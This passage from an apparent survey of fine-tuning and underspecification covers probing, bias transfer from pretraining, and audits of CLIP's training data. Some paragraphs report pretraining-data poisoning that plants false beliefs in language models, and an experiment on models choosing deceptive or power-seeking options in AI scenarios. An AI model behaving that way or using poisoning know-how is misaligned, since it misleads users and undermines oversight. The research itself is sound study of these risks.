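Compared with full fine-tuning, probing scored about 7 points higher on average and the two-step method about 10 points higher. Most of probing's lead comes from DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, where it was ahead by 18 to 24 points. On the other seven shifts, it was ahead by only about 1 point on average. The four ImageNet results also come from only one run per setting.

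Fine-tuning was more accurate than probing on ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.1, where the new images closely resemble the old ones. It was also more accurate on Living-17 when Kumar and colleagues deliberately used worse features, taken from an older pretrained network that was 10% less accurate on ImageNet. In that test, fine-tuning scored 71% OOD, compared with 66% for probing. Both exceptions are consistent with the theorem's conditions. They also mean that a developer needs to know how good the features are, and how far the new inputs will be from the old ones, to choose the better method.

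The evidence for the mechanism is mixed. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the OOD test data to pick the learning rate and stopping point, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% and probing 67.1%, which is consistent with the theory because its bound holds throughout training. They also measured how far the features of each Living-17 image moved. Under full fine-tuning, the average distance was 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images. The ID features moved further, as the theory implies, but in the linear theory features orthogonal to the training data don't move at all, and here the OOD features moved almost 90% as far as the ID features. The two-step method moved both kinds about a twentieth as far as full fine-tuning did. Perhaps it works mainly because it changes the network so little, whichever images the changes affect.

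In experiments by Juneja and colleagues, the two-step method did little to improve BERT's accuracy on the word-overlap test. The theorem assumes that if the features are good, a head fitted to the task data will also predict correctly on other data. But MNLI contains so little evidence against the overlap shortcut that a probed head may also rely on that shortcut.

### Robustness fades during fine-tuning

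To find when the damage occurs, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2022), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, measured effective robustness after every pass through the fine-tuning data. Effective robustness is how far a model's OOD accuracy exceeds the trend for models trained from scratch. They adapted models pretrained on ImageNet to CIFAR-10, and BiT models pretrained on Google's 300 million images to ImageNet. Effective robustness rose and peaked partway through fine-tuning. By the end, it had vanished on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, but some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Models trained from scratch had no significant effective robustness at any point.

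OOD accuracy kept rising along with ID accuracy while this happened, but by less than the trend predicts.

At its peak, the best BiT model correctly classified 10% of the images that every ordinary ImageNet model got wrong. Pretraining had apparently made different images hard for it than for the other models, and this difference mostly disappeared as training on ImageNet continued.

Preserving a network's accuracy on its pretraining task is not enough to preserve its effective robustness during fine-tuning. Andreassen and colleagues tested this by mixing pretraining images into the new training data. When a ResNet-18 was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 without those images, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. With them, accuracy fell only to 63%, but effective robustness was no better.

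### Training the head alone

Feature distortion can't be the whole explanation either. In most of the BiT runs, Andreassen and colleagues trained only the head and froze the features, so the features couldn't be distorted, but effective robustness still faded. When they compared head-only training with full training on six other networks, the two gave about the same effective robustness.

The same thing happens with CLIP, which can classify images zero-shot, meaning from category names with no task training. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports that a linear head trained on ImageNet raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points. Average accuracy on the shifted test sets fell slightly, with losses of 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet. A head trained on just 16 images per category was already less robust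 than zero-shot CLIP, although it only matched zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet.

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* and added full fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the largest CLIP model. The fourth column is approximate because it applies the trend line of Andreassen and colleagues to these results. The last row gives results for a remedy that averages the weights of the zero-shot and fully fine-tuned models.

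| Adaptation | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 76.6 | 70.5 | +5.8 | 89.0 | 77.7 | 73.4 |
| Head only | 85.2 | 75.8 | +0.3 | 85.3 | 76.1 | 72.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2 | 76.8 | −0.1 | 79.8 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Average of zero-shot and fully fine-tuned weights | 86.8 | 79.5 | +1.8 | 89.4 | 79.9 | 76.9 |

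Training only the head removed nearly all the effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. On ImageNet-A, training the head led to a loss of 1.6 points, and training the other layers as well led to a loss of another 10.7. Distorted features could explain the loss from training the other layers, but not the loss from training the head alone.

The first loss doesn't contradict the theorem, which compares fine-tuning with probing and doesn't cover zero-shot use. But it does suggest that the theorem's assumption of nearly perfect features fails for CLIP. If that assumption held, a head fitted to ImageNet would also be right on other images. CLIP's features probably include many that predict ImageNet's labels only within ImageNet, such as typical backgrounds, and a head trained there would learn to use them. That would be misspecification, which a good starting point can't fix. *Learning Transferable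 Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* raises spurious correlations as a possible cause but leaves the question open.

An experiment by Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) in *Spuriosity Rankings* supports this explanation. They ranked the training images in 357 ImageNet categories by how strongly each showed a known spurious cue, such as water around an otter. All 89 models they tested did worse on images without the cue, usually by 10 to 30 points. They then took five models, froze the features, and retrained only the head on the 100 images per category with the weakest cues. The accuracy gap fell below 5 points, while overall accuracy dropped by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on 100 random images per category did not close the gap. The frozen features could therefore support a much less biased classifier than the one the head had learned from ordinary ImageNet data.

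### Averaging the weights

The average in the table is a very simple calculation. If $\theta_0$ are the weights of the zero-shot model and $\theta_1$ those of the fine-tuned one, the new weights are

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

Wortsman and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 0.5$ when nothing is known about future inputs. For the large CLIP model, this setting beat full fine-tuning by 8.3 points on the shifted test sets and by 0.6 on ImageNet itself. It also beat the zero-shot model on all of them. On six further shifts, including satellite images and animal photographs, it gained between 1.7 and 23.2 points over fine-tuning and never lost more than 0.3 points of ID accuracy.

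Averaging the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models works because fine-tuning started from the zero-shot model, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between their weights. Averaging two unrelated networks normally produces a useless one. When only the head differs, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores, which makes the benefit easier to understand. Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot model was more confident on most shifted images, while the fine-tuned head was more confident on ImageNet images, so the averaged scores tended to follow whichever model was better on those images.

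In one of their comparisons, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points. A developer who tunes the learning rate on ID data therefore has almost no basis for choosing between models that behave very differently under shift. Underspecification can thus come from the settings of fine-tuning as well as its seed. Averaging partly avoids this problem because it makes the result much less sensitive to these settings.

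The method needs a model that can already do the task to some extent without training on it, which rules out many pretrained networks. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* also found that an equal mix was not best for models fine-tuned by its own method, possibly because their weights had moved out of the region where averaging works well.

### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

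More pretraining can do harm when the whole model is then fine-tuned, even though the theorem might suggest that it is always safer because better features make probing more reliable. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open one-billion-parameter language model, to follow instructions. Before this training, the model kept improving with more pretraining. After it, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. It was no better than a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

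The public checkpoints came from a single run whose learning rate was still falling, which could have distorted the comparison. Springer and colleagues therefore pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters, each with a learning rate that fell to zero. They then either added random noise to the models' weights or fine-tuned the models at a fixed learning rate. The same noise or fine-tuning did more damage to models that had been pretrained for longer. The gains from pretraining outweighed this growing sensitivity only at first.

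A linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose the pretraining task consists of separate features with strengths $\sigma_1^{\text{pre}} > \sigma_2^{\text{pre}} > \dots$, which the network learns one at a time, strongest first. The fine-tuning task needs the same features at different strengths $\sigma_i^{\text{ft}}$. A feature that pretraining has not reached stays at zero during fine-tuning, and its absence adds $(\sigma_i^{\text{pre}})^2$ to the error on the pretraining task. A feature that the network has learned moves to its new strength and adds $(\sigma_i^{\text{ft}} - \sigma_i^{\text{pre}})^2$ instead. Learning it was therefore harmful if

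$$\sigma_i^{\text{ft}} > 2\,\sigma_i^{\text{pre}}$$

When the strengths are 1 in pretraining and 3 in fine-tuning, the unlearned feature adds an error of 1 and the learned feature adds an error of 4. Penalising movement away from the pretrained weights delays the harm, but the model then learns the new task less well. Similarly, many of the small city models could not fit the new task when changes to their internal maps were penalised.

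*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) offers a later explanation based on the learning rate. It tracked sharpness, meaning how much a model's predictions change when its weights shift slightly, in five language models. Sharpness rose during pretraining, and in two models whose learning rate stayed constant before a late decay, the timing suggested that the decay caused the rise. The decay may be only part of the explanation, because the small models of Springer and colleagues all finished at a learning rate of zero and still became more sensitive with longer training.

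It is unclear how far the problem extends to large models. Springer and colleagues did not see it in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. They also measured lost skills and did not test which of two equally good rules a model learned. The lesson for underspecification is that a pretrained model's test scores before fine-tuning don't show how much of its behaviour will survive.

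### Knowledge that supports new learning

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, found a good predictor of which parts of a pretrained model's knowledge fine-tuning will build on. They took a relation that a language model had already learned, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary animal, so Europe became "crab" and Asia became "zebra". They fine-tuned the model on some of the places without mentioning continents, then tested it on the others. If fine-tuning builds on the model's knowledge of continents, a model trained to answer "crab" for Paris should also answer "crab" for Munich.

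The task is underspecified because a model can fit the training data by memorising a list. All the models reached 100% accuracy on the places they were trained on, but whether they extended the pattern to new places depended on the relation.

Before fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze measured how accurately a linear classifier could read the original answer, such as the continent, from the model's internal representation of each place. Across 70 relations, this accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with later success on new cases in each of eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for the size of the relation, how often its subjects appear in pretraining text, and how well the model could state the original facts. The ability to state the facts was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.63 to 0.74, so a model may be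 able to state where Munich is and still not use this information when it learns something new.

The mistakes followed the same pattern. Mehri and Schütze mapped each wrong animal back to the answer it stood for, then checked which of several explanations would have predicted that answer. When more than one did, they split the credit for the error equally. Over all models and relations, the linear classifier's top three guesses received 21.5% of the credit, compared with 8.8% when the wrong answers were shuffled. The top three answers of the model before fine-tuning received 11.5%, compared with 7.3% when shuffled. This fits the linear theory surprisingly well. Kumar and colleagues define good features as ones from which a linear head can read the right answer, and Mehri and Schütze measured something close to that in models where fine-tuning could change every weight. If fine-tuning had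 badly distorted the representations, a classifier fitted beforehand would have predicted the results poorly.

The evidence is correlational, since Mehri and Schütze did not experimentally change how linear a relation was. The new places also came from the same relation as the training examples, which makes this a milder test than a change from photographs to sketches. A linearly readable continent helps only if the continent is the property the developer intended. If the labels had followed another property that matched the continent in the training examples, the same structure would have led the model to the wrong rule.

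## Experiments that plant a bias in the pretraining data

Researchers can test which of a model's preferences came from its pretraining data by deliberately changing the data. Repeating the pretraining with new seeds can't show this, because the data stay the same. They add a known false pattern to one model's pretraining data, train a second model without it, and adapt both to a downstream task whose data don't contain the pattern, which leaves the task underspecified in that respect. Then they add the pattern to test inputs. If the first model responds to it more strongly than the second, and by more than chance would explain, the pretraining data caused the difference. Researchers call the persistence of such a bias after adaptation "bias transfer."

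### A yellow square on pictures of dogs

In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) ran this test with ImageNet, which has 118 classes of dog. They pasted a small yellow square onto some dog pictures and left the labels unchanged, so a network could learn to treat the square as a sign of a dog. They trained one ResNet-18 on these pictures and another on the unaltered ones, then adapted both to other image datasets that had no squares.

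To measure the effect, they took test images that a model classified correctly and counted how often adding the square made it go wrong:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = P\big[\,C(T(x)) \neq y \,\big|\, C(x) = y\,\big]$$

Here $C$ is the classifier, $y$ is the correct label and $T(x)$ is the image $x$ with the square added. ASR stands for "attack success rate", a term from computer security. A square can cover part of an object, so even the model with clean pretraining makes some of these errors, and the evidence for transfer is the difference in ASR between the two models.

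The gap appeared consistently across the downstream datasets when only a new final layer was trained on frozen features. It was smaller after full fine-tuning. Salman and colleagues also tested other architectures on CIFAR-10. The frozen-feature result held, but after full fine-tuning the square affected every other network less than it affected ResNet-18. The evidence that the square still has an effect after full fine-tuning therefore comes mostly from one small network.

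ASR counts any wrong answer, so it doesn't show that the adapted models classified the images as dogs. Some of the downstream tasks, such as telling aircraft models apart, have no dog class. The adapted models inherited a sensitivity to yellow squares, but they may not have inherited the association between yellow squares and dogs.

Salman and colleagues also varied the share of dog pictures with a square. More squares made the original ImageNet model more sensitive to them. But after adaptation, the size of the effect did not clearly depend on the number of squares in pretraining, and even a small share was enough for the bias to transfer. Perhaps the network needs only a few examples to form a feature that detects the square, and the new final layer determines how much that feature matters. Whatever the reason, a developer can't assume that a pattern is harmless downstream just because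 it was rare in pretraining.

To counter the planted bias, Salman and colleagues added squares to task images at random across all classes, so that the square no longer helped predict the class. This removed the bias under full fine-tuning but only reduced it when the features were frozen. A final layer can only reweight the features it receives, so if the frozen features mix the square with something useful, the layer can't discard the square without losing the useful part too.

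### Natural patterns

Few real datasets contain yellow squares, so Salman and colleagues repeated the test with patterns that occur in ordinary photographs.

In one experiment, the task was to tell cats from dogs in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. In the biased pretraining set, every dog appeared with a person and no cat did. The task data had 485 cats and 485 dogs, with no people. In another experiment, the task was to tell old faces from young ones in CelebA. The biased pretraining set had 4,000 old men and 4,000 young women, but only 1,000 young men and 1,000 old women.

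In their last experiment, Salman and colleagues tested biases that an ordinary ImageNet model already has, instead of planting one. The model tends to predict "tennis ball" when someone adds a yellow circle to a picture, and "chain-link fence" when someone overlays a chain pattern. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, which has neither class, added the circle or the chain pattern to every test image, and looked at how the predictions changed.

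| Pattern in the pretraining data | Task data | Frozen features | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square on dogs | no squares | bias persists | persists, but weaker |
| Yellow square on dogs | squares at random | partly persists | removed |
| People with dogs but not with cats | no people | persists | persists |
| Mostly old men and young women | women only, half of them old | persists | persists |
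| Mostly old men and young women | equal numbers of old and young men and women | persists | persists |
| ImageNet's own yellow circles and chain patterns | CIFAR-10 | persists | persists |

The fifth row is the most troubling because the network was still more sensitive to gender than one pretrained on balanced data, even though gender did not predict age in the task dataset of 10,000 faces and all of the network's weights could change. Full fine-tuning with random squares, by contrast, had removed the yellow-square bias. The gender bias may have persisted because pretraining and fine-tuning had the same task. The network could already sort faces by age fairly well, partly by using gender, so fine-tuning may have changed its features less.

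On images with the circle or chain pattern added, the fine-tuned CIFAR-10 models predicted one class far more often than the others, while the predictions of models trained from scratch stayed nearly uniform. The same happened on several other datasets, including photographs of birds. Biases can therefore transfer even when no one has tampered with the pretraining data. But Salman and colleagues chose cues that were easy to paste onto an image and that ImageNet models were known to use, so these results don't show how many of ImageNet's biases transfer. Covering a whole photograph with a chain pattern is also a drastic change, and a model that fails on it may still do well on the pictures its users submit. CLIP also learned false cues from the web, and finding those requires an audit of the pretraining data.

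### How much the task data can undo

In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) found a weaker effect when they fine-tuned every layer. They pretrained a ResNet-50 to classify CelebA faces by gender, which is an extreme way of making its features depend on gender. They also pretrained three control networks, one each to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned each network on 1,024 images to detect one of 11 other attributes, such as earrings, and measured bias as the difference between the false-alarm rates for women and for men.

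The gender network was more biased than all three controls on only four of the 11 attributes. Its pretraining mattered more when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the task data and when the attribute was harder to learn than gender. It mattered less as the task dataset grew. The difference between the gender network and a control disappeared at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

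Small changes to the task data also helped. In one test, Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned a widely used pretrained network on data in which women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. The network's false-alarm rates for women and men differed by 46 percentage points. Raising the women's share to 30%, only in the fine-tuning data, cut the difference to 27 points without reducing overall performance. At 40%, the difference was 5 points and performance fell slightly.

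Wang and Russakovsky attribute the difference between their findings and those of Salman and colleagues to frozen layers. Frozen layers can't be the full explanation, since the gender bias in the age experiment persisted after full fine-tuning on 10,000 images.

Fine-tuning may also reduce a model's dependence on a cue. In *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers*, Bruintjes and van Gemert (2025) estimated how much of a model's output depends on where things are in an image rather than what they look like. Models that started from an ImageNet checkpoint depended on position slightly less than models trained from scratch on the same task. But about 20% of the checkpoint's own output depended on position, more than in a model trained from scratch on satellite images, where position carries no information. Bruintjes and van Gemert conclude that ImageNet pretraining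 passes some of this position bias on. They did not plant a bias, and they trained each model only once, so the slight reduction could be chance. Depending less on position would also not always be an improvement. In one of their datasets, photographs of house numbers, the label is the middle digit, so a model needs position to do the task.

The best-known evidence that task data matter more comes from a language study, *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022). They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from online biographies with the pronouns removed, and to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. They changed the pretrained model rather than its data. In some runs they added noise to its word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words), in others they used a standard method to remove social bias from the embeddings,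 and in others they skipped pretraining.

These changes greatly altered the model's biases before fine-tuning but had little effect on them afterwards. At every strength of the bias-removal method, the classifier was still about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a "he" biography as from a "she" biography. In a regression, a 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies within an occupation was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of correct answers for "she" to those for "he". A reduction in the pretrained model's bias as large as the one the removal method produced for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio.

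This fits with the results of Salman and colleagues once we separate misspecification from underspecification. The biographies contain the bias, so training on them pushes a model towards it from any starting point. Another experiment by Steed and colleagues was more like the yellow square experiment. They removed every mention of words such as "gay" and "Muslim" from the Wikipedia comments, so that the task data no longer determined how a model should treat them. The pretrained model's pattern of false alarms across these words barely changed, with a correlation of 0.93 between the patterns before and after the removal. For a model without pretraining, the correlation was 0.09. Steed and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa had learned from insults on the web that "gay" signals toxicity. But a few mentions in the task data were enough to give the model without pretraining the same biases.

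Deleting the words therefore made pretraining more important, the opposite of what a developer would want. Balancing the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies within each occupation didn't help the pretrained model either. Even with equal numbers, a model can still learn from differences in how people write about men and women.

### Larger language models

Most recent work on larger models compares existing models. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) dispute the assumption that bias doesn't transfer, which they attribute to findings on fine-tuned models like RoBERTa. They tested four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two occupations. In each model, gender bias across 40 occupations before and after prompting had a correlation of at least 0.94. This is not very surprising, because a prompt leaves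 the weights unchanged. Bias can also weaken while the correlation stays high. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, a prompt without examples cut the average bias from 22% to 10%.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* swapped the instruction data of two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number in the question. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data, but neither grouping separated the models clearly. On a scale where 0 means overlapping groups and 1 means perfectly separate ones, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so the swap can't isolate the effect of the pretraining data.

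Other biases appear mainly after pretraining. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that cues such as a user's stated opinion almost never swayed pretrained models. The models' internal activity contained a faint trace of the bias, which later training made three to five times stronger.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, found that false beliefs planted in 0.1% of a language model's pretraining data still affected its answers after it had been trained as a chatbot. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that the effect depends on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the data, but does not test whether it survives realistic post-training.

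In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind on general behaviour. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. For two of the models, about 1% of the text was invented documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. For another model, they filtered out most discussion of AI. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios and asked which of two options, one good and one bad, an AI assistant would choose. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each model chose the bad option before any post-training.

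| Pretraining data | Scenarios covered by the invented documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text had only a slight overall preference for the good option. The documents about good behaviour produced a strong preference, which carried over to scenarios that no document described. The documents about bad behaviour had little effect.

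Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AI chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The safety examples in the post-training data were mostly about toxic content and dangerous requests, whereas the test scenarios involved behaviour such as deception and seeking power. Post-training therefore left much of this behaviour undetermined, and pretraining still influenced it. Post-training aimed at these scenarios might have narrowed the gap. Tice and colleagues also pretrained each model only once, and the models are much less capable than current ones, so the size of the effect in a deployed chatbot is unknown.

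Even the direction of the effect can be hard to predict. After post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI chose the bad option less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clearer representation of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of that behaviour.

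## Audits of web-scale pretraining data

Planting a bias in pretraining data can show that a model carries it into a new task, but not which biases ordinary pretraining data contain. To find out, researchers audit the data that developers actually use. They search it for images like those in the test sets, retrain models without some of the images, or look for conditions in which finished models fail. Most of these audits concern CLIP, because its accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image is some of the best-known evidence that large-scale pretraining selects the intended rule. CLIP may have learned better rules than earlier models, or its pretraining data may have included the test conditions.

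OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another does the same for each caption. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the embeddings of the $i$-th image and its caption in a batch of $N$ pairs, training minimises

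$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{x_i^\top y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{x_i^\top y_j/\tau}} \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{x_i^\top y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{x_j^\top y_i/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. This contrastive loss is small when each image is more similar to its own caption than to the other captions, and each caption is more similar to its own image than to the other images. To classify an image zero-shot, CLIP compares its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a polar bear" and picks the closest.

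The loss doesn't specify which part of an image should match the caption. If nearly every picture of a polar bear shows snow, a network can lower the loss by matching the words "polar bear" to snow.

### Why CLIP is robust

Most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, while OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 6. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible reasons for this difference: the number of training images, the kinds of image, the captions, the prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss. Earlier work had ruled out the number of images, because training on a random subset lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness (out-of-distribution accuracy beyond the usual trend).

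To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained one set of models on these images with their text and another on the same images with class labels. The models trained with text followed roughly the same trend as ordinary ImageNet models. However, the best text-trained model reached only 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on ImageNet Sketch, so the test covers only models with low accuracy.

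They also ran the reverse comparison on 15 million captioned Flickr photographs. They trained an ordinary classifier using only the class names found in the captions as labels, and it was about as accurate as a CLIP model. When the training images were the same, captions gave no more robustness than labels.

Fang and colleagues concluded that the main cause of CLIP's robustness to distribution shift was the greater diversity of its training images. Captions help indirectly by letting developers train on images that nobody has labelled. This finding doesn't rule out that language affects which rule a model learns, because the comparison models had class labels, which also name the object.

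Diverse pretraining data could help a network do well on robustness tests in two ways. The network might learn features that work on any image, or the data might include images like those in the tests. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) provides some evidence for the second explanation. It found that CLIP's robustness on natural shifts did not extend to the study's other robustness tests, and that a small sample of CLIP's training data contained images similar to those in the natural test sets.

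### Removing similar images

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested the second explanation by retraining. They used LAION-400M, a public collection of web images and captions, and removed duplicates, which left about 200 million pairs. They measured the similarity of two images by the cosine similarity $s$ between their CLIP embeddings.

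The accuracy of a CLIP model trained on LAION depended strongly on how similar a sketch was to its nearest training image, ranging from 35% for sketches with no similar image in LAION to as much as 69% for those with a near-duplicate. About 3.1% of the images in ImageNet Sketch had near-duplicates in LAION, while 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set.

Easy sketches may also be common ones, so this correlation doesn't prove that similar training images caused the higher accuracy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed every LAION image $x$ that was closer to some test image $t$ than any ImageNet training image was:

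$$s(t,x) > \max_{x' \in \text{ImageNet}} s(t,x')$$

A CLIP model trained without the 8.3 million images closest to ImageNet Sketch scored 44.78% on the sketches, down from 50.21%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14%, so the similar images accounted for only about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point advantage. Removing the images closest to ObjectNet or ImageNet-V2 changed accuracy even less.

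This procedure can remove a sketch of a dog and leave sketches of cats, horses and chairs. The model could then learn what sketches look like from those, and what dogs look like from photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues pointed out this possibility. They did not try to remove every sketch, because that would require a nearly perfect style classifier and a clear definition of a sketch.

### Removing whole styles

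A year later, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues built such a classifier for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They hand-labelled 19,000 LAION images and 12,000 test images as natural (photographs and other images with fine texture), renditions (sketches, paintings and graphics with simplified texture), or ambiguous. They then trained one classifier for natural images and another for renditions. The rendition classifier used the density-ratio method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues had developed to find out-of-support images.

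At least 7.9% of the LAION images were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. The earlier study had left most of the LAION renditions in. Even after it removed the images closest to six test sets at once, at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions.

They collected 57 million natural images and trained CLIP on those alone, then compared it with CLIP models trained on equally large datasets that included renditions. They also removed test images of the wrong style. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on the cleaned tests.

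| 57 million training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million replaced with renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

CLIP trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions and no worse on natural images. The ratio between the first and last rows' accuracy on renditions stayed about the same for training sets of 4 to 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result to hold for larger sets but did not test any.

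The natural-only set also excluded ambiguous images, such as collages, and their absence could explain some of the loss. But adding clear renditions was enough to restore accuracy, so ambiguous images aren't necessary for it.

The two studies are compatible. CLIP seems able to combine what it learned about dogs from photographs with what it learned about sketches from sketches of other things, but it transfers much less from photographs alone. Even so, models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

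These results support the suspicion that much of CLIP's apparent extrapolation in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' experiments came from having seen similar images in pretraining, since sketches were out-of-support for ImageNet but in-support for CLIP. But this explanation doesn't account for all of CLIP's robustness. The model trained only on natural images kept its full effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, though its 57 million photographs may have included the unusual angles and settings that ObjectNet tests.

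### The alignment hypothesis

Even if pretraining included similar images, the model may not have learned to connect them with the right words. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, proposed that this connection predicts success after fine-tuning better than the presence of similar images does. For an image $I$ with the correct label $T$, they defined the alignment score as

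$$\mathrm{Alignment}(I,T) = \frac{f_I(I)^\top f_T(T)}{\lVert f_I(I)\rVert\,\lVert f_T(T)\rVert}$$

where $f_I$ and $f_T$ are the pretrained image and text networks and $T$ is a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". They computed the score before any fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned the model on several kinds of image, such as sketches and product photographs, and tested it on a kind it had not been fine-tuned on.

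Similarity to the nearest LAION image predicted accuracy only weakly. Alignment was a strong predictor, with accuracy close to zero at the lowest alignment scores and nearly perfect at high ones. Teterwak and colleagues' alignment hypothesis is that fine-tuned models do well on an unfamiliar kind of image if, and only if, pretraining had already aligned the images with their labels.

They used the score to divide five standard benchmarks into well-learned and poorly learned images. They discarded images that scored below 0.15, because many had the wrong label, and images that scored above 0.4, because these often contained the label as written text. They set the boundary between the two groups at 0.21, where accuracy began to rise steeply. This choice was partly subjective, and they released the scores so that others could try different boundaries.

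In many of the poorly learned images, the object was small or less prominent than its surroundings. For example, some pictures labelled "bed" showed a child's entire bedroom.

They tested twelve ways of fine-tuning. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for some of them, for the zero-shot model, and for a model that also trained on the target kind of image, which serves as an upper bound.

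| Method | Well-learned images | Poorly learned images |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, no fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 72.0 | 47.7 |
| MPA: averages the weights from different points in training | 79.8 | 53.0 |
| MIRO: keeps features close to the pretrained ones | 81.7 | 52.4 |
| MIRO and MPA together | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| CLIPood: keeps both weights and outputs close to the pretrained ones | 84.7 | 57.1 |
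| Upper bound, trained on the target kind | 91.0 | 75.8 |

Every method averaged between 45.8% and 57.2% on the poorly learned images, far below the upper bound. The upper bound was also lower on these images, so some of them are hard for any model.

About two thirds of CLIPood's shortfall comes from one benchmark, TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife camera photographs. CLIPood scored 19.9% on its poorly learned images, compared with 83.2% for the upper bound. The pattern holds without TerraIncognita, but the failure is much milder. On the other four benchmarks, CLIPood averaged 7.6 points below the upper bound for poorly learned images and 0.4 points below for well-learned ones.

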